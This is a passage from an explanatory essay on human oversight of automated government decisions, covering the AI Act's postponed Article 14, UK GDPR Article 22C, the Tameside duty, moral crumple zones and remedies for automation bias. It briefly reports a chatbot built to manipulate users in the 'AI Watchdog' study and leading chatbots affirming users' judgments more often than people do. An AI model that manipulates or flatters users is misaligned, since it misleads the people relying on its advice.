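None of these Article 14 duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the AI Act to delay the rules for high-risk uses such as benefits and policing. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before those rules were due to start. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain both Article 14 and the duties of agencies that use these systems. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act*.

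| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Applies |
| AI Act bans on some forms of individual crime prediction and on live remote identification by police, with exceptions | Apply since February 2025 |
| AI Act Article 14, for listed uses such as benefits and policing | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 14, for AI built into regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

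One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

Human involvement also affects the scope of the bans. The ban on crime prediction covers assessments based solely on profiling or personality traits. It does not cover a program that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Where the Act permits live face recognition, the police may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

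The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rest on a high-risk system's output, including decisions made by a person. This right would fill part of the gap that Article 22 leaves. The right itself has not been postponed, but the classification of high-risk systems it depends on has, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. Article 22 may change too. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a wider package, proposed by the Commission in November 2025, that includes amendments to the GDPR.

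### Article 22C and the gap it leaves

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22C, an organisation that makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement must tell them about the decision. It must also let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

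Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The legal charity Public Law Project had objected in evidence to Parliament that the change would remove an important right for all decisions except those using especially sensitive data, such as health records. The objection fairly describes what people lost, though a clear right to challenge an automated decision could help some claimants more than a ban with exceptions.

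The test depends on whether human involvement is meaningful, a term the Act does not define. It says only that whoever applies the test must consider how far the decision is reached by profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations specifying whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK regulator, the ICO, asks whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO found that most employers using automated recruitment tools thought the tools only provided "decision support", but the evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making decisions alone.

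The police have parallel rules, with an extra exemption that lets them withhold the safeguards, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, if they promptly reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. The Act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an intelligence officer could have opened the file but never did.

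Suppose a program automatically cuts one claimant's housing benefit and recommends the same cut for the warehouse worker whose employer had paid arrears. Her caseworker reads the file for several minutes, sees the score of 0.82 and agrees. Only the first claimant gets the four safeguards in Article 22C, although the program made the same mistake about both of them.

She can still appeal under benefits law, ask the agency for a copy of her data and have mistakes in it corrected. The GDPR's right of access also applies when a human takes part in the decision, although *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it covers only solely automated decisions. When a human takes part, the person loses the specific right to learn about the logic behind an automated decision. The warehouse worker may still need that information, because she cannot easily challenge the rule about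 typical months if she does not know it exists.

An agency's own account of its reviews can also be wrong. In the earlier example, caseworkers had time to read only a third of 1,000 proposed cuts and signed the rest unread. Under the ICO's test, the unread cuts, about 667 of them, had no meaningful human involvement, so Article 22C should apply to them. But all 1,000 files would have a signature, and a claimant would have no way to know whether a caseworker had read theirs.

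Better supervision of caseworkers would solve that problem, but the computer's answer could still sway them. The volunteers in Howard's face-matching experiment looked at the pictures carefully and still shifted their answers towards the computer's label. An official who did the same would probably count as meaningfully involved.

### The Tameside duty

Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older rule of English public law fills part of this gap. Before making a decision, a public authority must take reasonable steps to find out what it needs to know. The rule comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils quickly while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought this unreasonable and ordered the council to follow the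 previous plan to abolish the grammar schools.

Lord Diplock, one of the judges in the House of Lords, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could carry out a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers, so he had not informed himself adequately.

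Huq would apply the same reasoning to AI. If a recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should look into both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. The more heavily officials rely on the system, the more the authority should know about it. In the warehouse worker's case, this could mean asking her about the £1,700 in March and finding out how often the program misreads irregular wages. An agency that knew its program made mistakes but had never counted them would be in much the same position as the minister.

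The argument has the advantage of placing the duty on the authority. A caseworker cannot test the program on thousands of old claims, but the authority can do it or make the vendor do it. The duty also applies however carefully the caseworker read the file, so the caseworker's signature cannot remove it.

But this protection is limited, because authorities mostly decide for themselves how much to investigate, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Huq notes that the academic lawyer Paul Craig doubts this standard is demanding enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because information about a system's reliability can become central to a rational decision when officials rely heavily on the system. That is plausible, but it is an argument for how judges should apply the rule. A claimant would have to go to court to test it, and people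 who don't know that a program influenced the decision are unlikely to do so.

### The Joint Committee's finding

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not make human involvement meaningful. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (UK Parliament, 2026), calls for clearer and stronger rules in the UK GDPR.

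The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Crick is a government scientific adviser but wrote in a personal capacity.

These conditions cover most of the ways a review can fail. Independence is the hardest to establish, because an AI estimate can sway even experts, as it did Rosbach's pathologists. A regulator could check whether caseworkers have the wage record and the power to reject a cut. To check independence, it would have to compare their decisions with and without the program's recommendation.

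The committee's proposals are not law. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green's survey suggests that the problem is common well beyond Europe. He found 41 laws, proposed laws, pieces of official guidance and documents on particular risk scores that dealt with human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 does. The others emphasised the official's discretion or, at the strictest, required meaningful human input. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use face recognition for some high-impact decisions only if a person meaningfully reviews them.

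His first finding is that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies require. Some later evidence supports him. Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro's survey of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

Beating the better of the two is hard, though, and people can fail to do it while still correcting some of the machine's mistakes. The hotline staff in Allegheny County corrected many scores that were too low, which is evidence against a general claim that officials cannot oversee an algorithm. It is consistent with a more cautious version of Green's finding, that a government should not assume its officials can oversee an algorithm until it has tested them.

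The second finding is that requiring human oversight lends legitimacy to flawed systems. Article 22C encourages this because adding an effective reviewer removes the duty to provide four safeguards, and adding an ineffective one appears to remove it until somebody investigates. Green would make agencies justify using the algorithm at all.

### Dignity, explanation and appeal

Green judges oversight mainly by whether it prevents harm from algorithms, but people may want a human decision-maker for other reasons. Crick cites Rebecca Crootof and colleagues (2023), who distinguish several roles for a human in the loop, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, taking responsibility for them, slowing the process down, and helping those affected deal with the system. Some people also find it degrading for a machine alone to decide whether they can pay the rent.

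On this view, the caseworker may be worth having even if the number of errors stays the same. Suppose the warehouse worker has lost her entitlement for a good reason. A caseworker who explains the rule, listens to her and tells her how to appeal shows her more respect than sending an automatic letter would, and helps her make a better decision about whether to appeal.

This is a good reply to anyone who would remove human reviewers because they catch few errors. It is a much weaker defense of a policy that only requires somebody to approve the computer's output. The warehouse worker gets no explanation if she never hears from the caseworker, and an appeal does little good if the person hearing it cannot change the result.

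Article 22C provides for an explanation, a hearing and a challenge, but only when no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Oddly, someone whose caseworker silently agreed with the program may therefore have less right to be heard than someone whose case no official saw.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when something goes wrong, despite having only limited control. This protects the system and the organisations behind it.

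One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States. A relief valve stuck open, but a control room light suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the equipment had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame went to the operators. Elish also discusses the Air France accident of 2009.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) links meaningful human control to concern about responsibility gaps, where nobody can properly answer for what a system did. A moral crumple zone is a different failure, in which someone does answer for the system's actions but bears too much of the blame.

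Suppose the caseworker approves the cut to the warehouse worker's benefit, and the worker falls behind with her rent and complains. The record has the caseworker's name and a ticked box confirming the review. Managers had assigned 120 files for a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which left 3 minutes 45 seconds for each. The vendor had written the rule that treated March as a typical month, and the managers had never tested it on irregular wages. If the agency disciplines the caseworker and changes nothing else, it makes the caseworker a moral crumple zone, and the next person with arrears will probably have the same trouble.

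Some blame would be fair if the caseworker had had 20 minutes, could see the arrears on the screen, and worked for a manager who accepted overrides, although the rule would still be wrong. An investigator could give the same file to 20 of the caseworker's colleagues under the original conditions. If 18 approved the cut, the conditions would explain the mistake better than carelessness would, but if only two did, the caseworker would deserve more blame.

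Elish's cases show how blame can fall on the operator, but not how often it does. The Royal Commission into Robodebt directed much of its criticism at ministers and senior officials. The law also makes it somewhat harder to shift blame to the operator. Huq notes that legal responsibility for an AI-assisted decision stays with the public authority, and the EDPS warns against adding a human to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. A caseworker can still lose a job or a reputation without being a defendant in court.

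An agency can end up in a similar position to its caseworker. The Joint Committee found that powerful technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems and are often less able to identify the risks. If the vendor refuses to reveal the rule about typical months, the agency may have to answer for a fault it had little chance of finding.

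## Ways to keep supervisors able to intervene

To choose a remedy, an agency has to know what is preventing a supervisor from intervening. Practice may restore a fading skill, but it does not help someone who can see that an output is wrong and has no authority to change it. Similarly, disciplining a caseworker for approving a mistaken benefit cut does not help the next claimant if the caseworker still has too little time for each file.

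### Practice without the machine

To counter skill decay, Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that seemed laughable, giving them simulator practice. A crude simulator can teach how a process basically behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can include an unknown fault, so she recommended teaching general strategies for working out what is wrong. She saw little sense in training people to follow instructions and then relying on them to work out what the instructions didn't cover. She also noted that operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because their ordinary work gives them so little practice.

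Practice has to resemble the problem supervisors will eventually face. Airline pilots who said they sometimes practised for puzzling readings did no better than the other pilots when every airspeed reading was false.

A benefits office could hide the score on a few claims each week and have each caseworker decide them from the documents alone. Four claims at 40 minutes each would take about 7% of a 37.5-hour week. Some of these claims should be unflagged, so that recent recruits learn what an ordinary sound claim looks like. The office would also have to tell caseworkers which decisions were wrong, since daily practice alone seems to have taught the passport officers White studied very little. A police unit could easily provide that feedback by using pairs of photographs of people whose identities it already knows.

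### Sharing the work differently

To protect awareness, designers can leave the person part of the task. Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002), in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, cite a 1990 experiment by Crocoll and Coury in which people coped better with unreliable automation when it only gathered and analysed information than when it also helped with decisions. For the warehouse worker's claim, the program could show her March wages beside those for February and April without proposing a cut.

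Adaptive automation moves work between the person and the machine during a job. It can hand a task back at set intervals to keep the person involved, or it can respond to how busy the person is. Kaber and colleagues tested the workload-based kind on 40 students who cleared simulated aircraft while watching a gauge. When a student's score on the gauge fell below a level based on their own practice, an experimenter switched on automation for one stage of the aircraft task until the score recovered. Four groups each had a different stage automated, and a fifth worked by hand throughout.

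In the second of two 20-minute trials, students whose automation carried out actions did better than the manual group, even during the minutes when they worked by hand. Students also watched the gauge better while the automation gathered information or carried out actions than while it analysed information, perhaps because the analysis came with extra displays. Kaber and colleagues concluded that people adapt to changes of control more easily in simple sensory and physical work than in analysis and decisions. The evidence is fairly weak because each group had only eight students. The researchers also measured routine performance and workload, which are poor guides to how people would respond to a wrong output.

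An office could have its program decide simple claims on busy days and caseworkers decide them on quiet days. The handover would be much easier than in an aircraft because each claim is a separate file. But an office with a permanent backlog has no quiet days, so its managers would have to set a minimum share of claims for caseworkers to decide.

### Showing what the system is doing

Better displays are another remedy for lost awareness. Designers call the aim of such displays transparency, but Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that the word has two opposite meanings. An operator may see into the automation and observe its goals, activities and limits, or may see through it and hardly notice that it is there. Correspondence with the regulator indicates that the developers of MCAS, the 737 MAX software, deliberately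 chose the second kind. An agency that asks a vendor for a transparent system should therefore specify which kind it wants.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested whether showing operators what automation is doing improves their performance. They ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In two of them, displays showed the activity of simple automatic devices, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions, and the crews performed better, as the principle predicts. In the third, automation with dedicated displays took over carrying out procedures, and the benefit did not reappear.

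One possible reason is that an operator can judge a valve controller by comparing two numbers, but judging a procedure requires knowing what should happen next and why. However, the third experiment changed both the displays and the type of automation, so either could be responsible. Military research on software agents has also had mixed results. In the studies that Skraaning and colleagues reviewed, showing more of an agent's reasoning improved performance only some of the time and had little or no effect on awareness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, lists example-based explanations, explanations of the factors behind an output, and displays of the AI's uncertainty as having no effect on whether people relied on the advice appropriately.

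These findings favour giving the caseworker evidence to check over an explanation of the program's reasoning. For the warehouse worker's claim, the March wage record with the £800 of arrears on a separate line would help more than a note about an "unusual income pattern". Bainbridge warned that automation can hide a growing fault by compensating for it, and thought that automatic systems should fail obviously. The Boeing 747's autopilot hid a fault in this way when an engine failed. A benefits program could also make its failures obvious by giving no score when a month's wages are missing or nearly double the usual amount.

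People taking over also need time to absorb what a display shows. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An officer joining a face-recognition deployment could likewise spend 15 minutes beside the colleague they will relieve.

### Planted test cases

Airport security staff search X-ray images for weapons that almost never appear. To keep screeners alert, many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener presses a button to report it and learns at once that it was a test. The added pictures make targets less rare, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 laboratory study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the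 images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Bainbridge knew of proposals to add artificial signals, but warned against adding them by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting the computer. The airport method mostly avoids this problem, since a fake gun in a bag gives the screener no reason to distrust the X-ray machine. A planted mistake in a benefits program is riskier because the caseworker sees the program itself go wrong.

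Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and the agency adds 20 wrong ones as tests. If caseworkers then catch eight of the ten real mistakes instead of five, the tests prevent three wrong decisions. But if caseworkers also become more suspicious and reject an extra 0.5% of the 990 correct recommendations, they add about five wrong decisions. The agency could reduce this risk by revealing each test as soon as the caseworker has decided, and by publishing the program's real error rate separately. It should also build the tests from closed cases, so that they don't affect anyone's rent. The agency could use the pooled results from the office to estimate what share of errors caseworkers catch, which it can't learn from their signatures.

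Planted tests may be more useful in London's live face recognition, where false alerts are now very rare. A supervisor could send officers in the van a fake alert pairing two lookalikes from a test set. The alert must never reach colleagues on the street, who might act on it before the officers in the van had decided whether the faces matched.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Several remedies for automation bias, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they accept an answer. They began in fields such as medicine and aviation, with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

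The best-known trial with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The researchers analysed the answers of 199 online workers who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw each suggestion immediately, while others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it.

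| | No AI | AI suggestion shown immediately | AI suggestion with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing functions improved correct choices by 0.66 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, and reduced wrongful agreement by 0.36. They still undid less than half of the harm from the wrong suggestions, since people without AI did much better on those questions. Overall, the forcing functions made almost no difference. If the averages combine simply, people with forcing functions were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 72% for the others. People with forcing functions caught more of the AI's errors but rejected more of its good advice,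 so whether the functions are worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. *An Experimental Comparison* notes that the designs that work best are often the most frustrating, and *Who Does What?*, a review of AI roles in decision-making, cites findings that forcing functions can worsen automation bias or contribute to doctors' "alert fatigue". Requiring more effort from people does not always help more. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. A warning at the right moment cut the share of manipulative recommendations they followed from 72% to 54%. Also requiring a written response brought no detectable further improvement, though with 30 people in each group the trial could have missed a small one. Bainbridge similarly doubted that making operators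 keep a log would help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Supervisors who record a judgment before seeing a machine's output may still change it afterward. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who rated mammograms and then saw an AI system's output. Some changed a rating because the output showed something they had missed, and others because they trusted the system more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the system. Recording the first rating still lets an auditor see how often people changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the output.

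*A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) recommends a related procedure, linear sequential unmasking, for psychiatric and psychological experts in court cases. The procedure controls the order in which experts receive information because, the paper argues, being aware of one's own bias is not enough. A detective could follow the same principle by writing down the features visible in a blurry still before opening the software's list of candidates, though an officer responding to a live alert would rarely have time to do this.

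Judging first also reduces the time the machine saves. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, double-reading a mammogram took 21 seconds on average without AI and 13 seconds with it. Radiologists using AI raised fewer false alarms but also detected 7% fewer of the cancers. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer too. In the earlier example, adding five minutes to each of the 65 flagged claims would take nearly five and a half hours. An office could limit judging first to large cuts and to the kinds of claim the program often gets wrong.

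### Time, authority and feedback

Thinking first takes time, and when Rosbach and colleagues tested pathologists, time pressure made the errors from AI advice larger. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, a caseworker can do about 37 a day, far fewer than the 120 that managers assigned in the earlier example. An agency that cannot triple its staff would do better to choose which files get a proper review.

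The 12 graders in the 2025 workshops of Faas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after trying to regrade every test. They designed screens that would direct them to the tests that mattered, such as borderline fails and those with answers the AI was unsure about. Two of the four groups left out an accept or reject button for each test so that nobody would feel obliged to mark them all. The workshops are evidence of what reviewers want, but the researchers did not test whether the screens would help them catch more errors. A list that starts with the AI's least confident answers would also put its most confident mistakes last, where reviewers could miss them. If a benefits office adopts such a design, claimants whose files staff skip should get the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

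Real authority to override a program includes being able to do so as easily as agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which people were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra work. An office that wants written reasons could ask for them in a random sample of all decisions, instead of only when a caseworker disagrees with the program. Spain's police could let officers lower a VioGén score with a supervisor's agreement, though that extra step may be sensible because a mistake could lead to a woman's death.

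Feedback affects motivation as well as skill. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors' job included reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students, at least five a week. They found the work repetitive and, in one tutor's words, didn't "know whether it helps". In week 9 the researchers let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, message students and receive comments on their reviews. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier criticisms to revise the assistant's instructions.

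The tutors liked the filter and the sharing most, and all but one rated their sense of mastery higher. But they remained unsure whether their reviews made a difference, because the assistant had changed only once. They had also given contradictory advice, because nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard or help people discuss one, but that somebody in charge has to set it. The study cannot show that the new interface improves error detection, because it did not measure this and only eight tutors used the interface, for about three weeks. Caseworkers who never hear what happened on appeal would recognize the tutors' doubt about whether their reviews mattered.

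A benefits office could send caseworkers the results of appeals and of rechecks on randomly chosen refusals that nobody appealed. It could also hold a monthly meeting on disputed files, where a manager decides how to treat arrears and tells the vendor to change the program.

### Justifying and auditing the system

Green would start with the agency instead of the reviewer, requiring it to publish a written justification and win approval from the public or an elected body before using an algorithm. The agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the algorithm is, as Green believes police face recognition is. If not, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs.

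| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all of the decision | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people to oversee the algorithm must also show that they can do it. Green suggests testing the arrangement on lay people, then on practitioners, and continuing to monitor it in use. One of Green's models for public approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have needed the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

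The proposal puts the burden on the people who choose the system, who could no longer rely on a caseworker's signature in place of a test. But democratic approval protects unpopular groups less reliably. For example, an elected parliament passed the law behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Tests before launch are also unlikely to reveal complacency that takes a year to develop, so the later monitoring matters as much as the first report.

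Sampling audits can provide some of that monitoring. An auditor picks decisions at random, including unflagged claims, and decides each one again without seeing the program's output or the caseworker's answer. This can reveal misses that no caseworker would see, but finding rare errors requires large samples. In the earlier example, four of the 935 unflagged claims were faulty, and an audit of 100 of the 935 would miss all four about 64% of the time. If auditors check 300 random decisions from a large caseload and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

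Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends on relations among people, including professionals, their colleagues, the system's developers, and those it affects. She draws on Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology and policing develops through these relations. Banks worries that a precise score or a fluent answer gives professionals less reason to consult a colleague. She cites a study in which leading chatbots affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did.

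This theory fits the case of a faulty wage rule, though no trial has shown that more contact leads to fewer errors. Twenty caseworkers who each see a few odd claims may recognise the pattern when they talk to each other. A developer can then correct the rule, and a claimant can explain her arrears over the phone. But contact is not enough by itself. Colleen Taylor warned senior managers about Robodebt, and they did not stop the scheme.

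### Checks worth dropping

Some human checks are not worth repairing because the reviewer adds more errors than they remove, and training may not change that if the program is nearly always right. Bainbridge thought failures that develop within a few seconds needed a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Green's table leads to a similar choice for public decisions. An office could let a program raise every payment each year by a fixed formula, audit a sample of the results, and leave people to judge whether a claimant's explanation is believable.

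Evidence from child protection is a good reason not to apply this too widely. In the trial that *Better Together?* describes, giving workers an algorithm's score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. Workers directed more investigations to children at greater risk without mechanically following the score, and notes of their discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to other information. Grimon and Mills calculate that workers and the algorithm together would be more efficient and fairer than the algorithm alone. This is an estimate, because they did not test a fully automated service, but it is a serious argument for keeping people in decisions where they have information that the algorithm lacks.

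The need to keep supervisors able to intervene does not justify keeping signatures on files that nobody reads. If caseworkers stopped signing them, claimants would lose no protection, and the agency could no longer treat the decisions as human ones or withhold the safeguards that apply to automated decisions.
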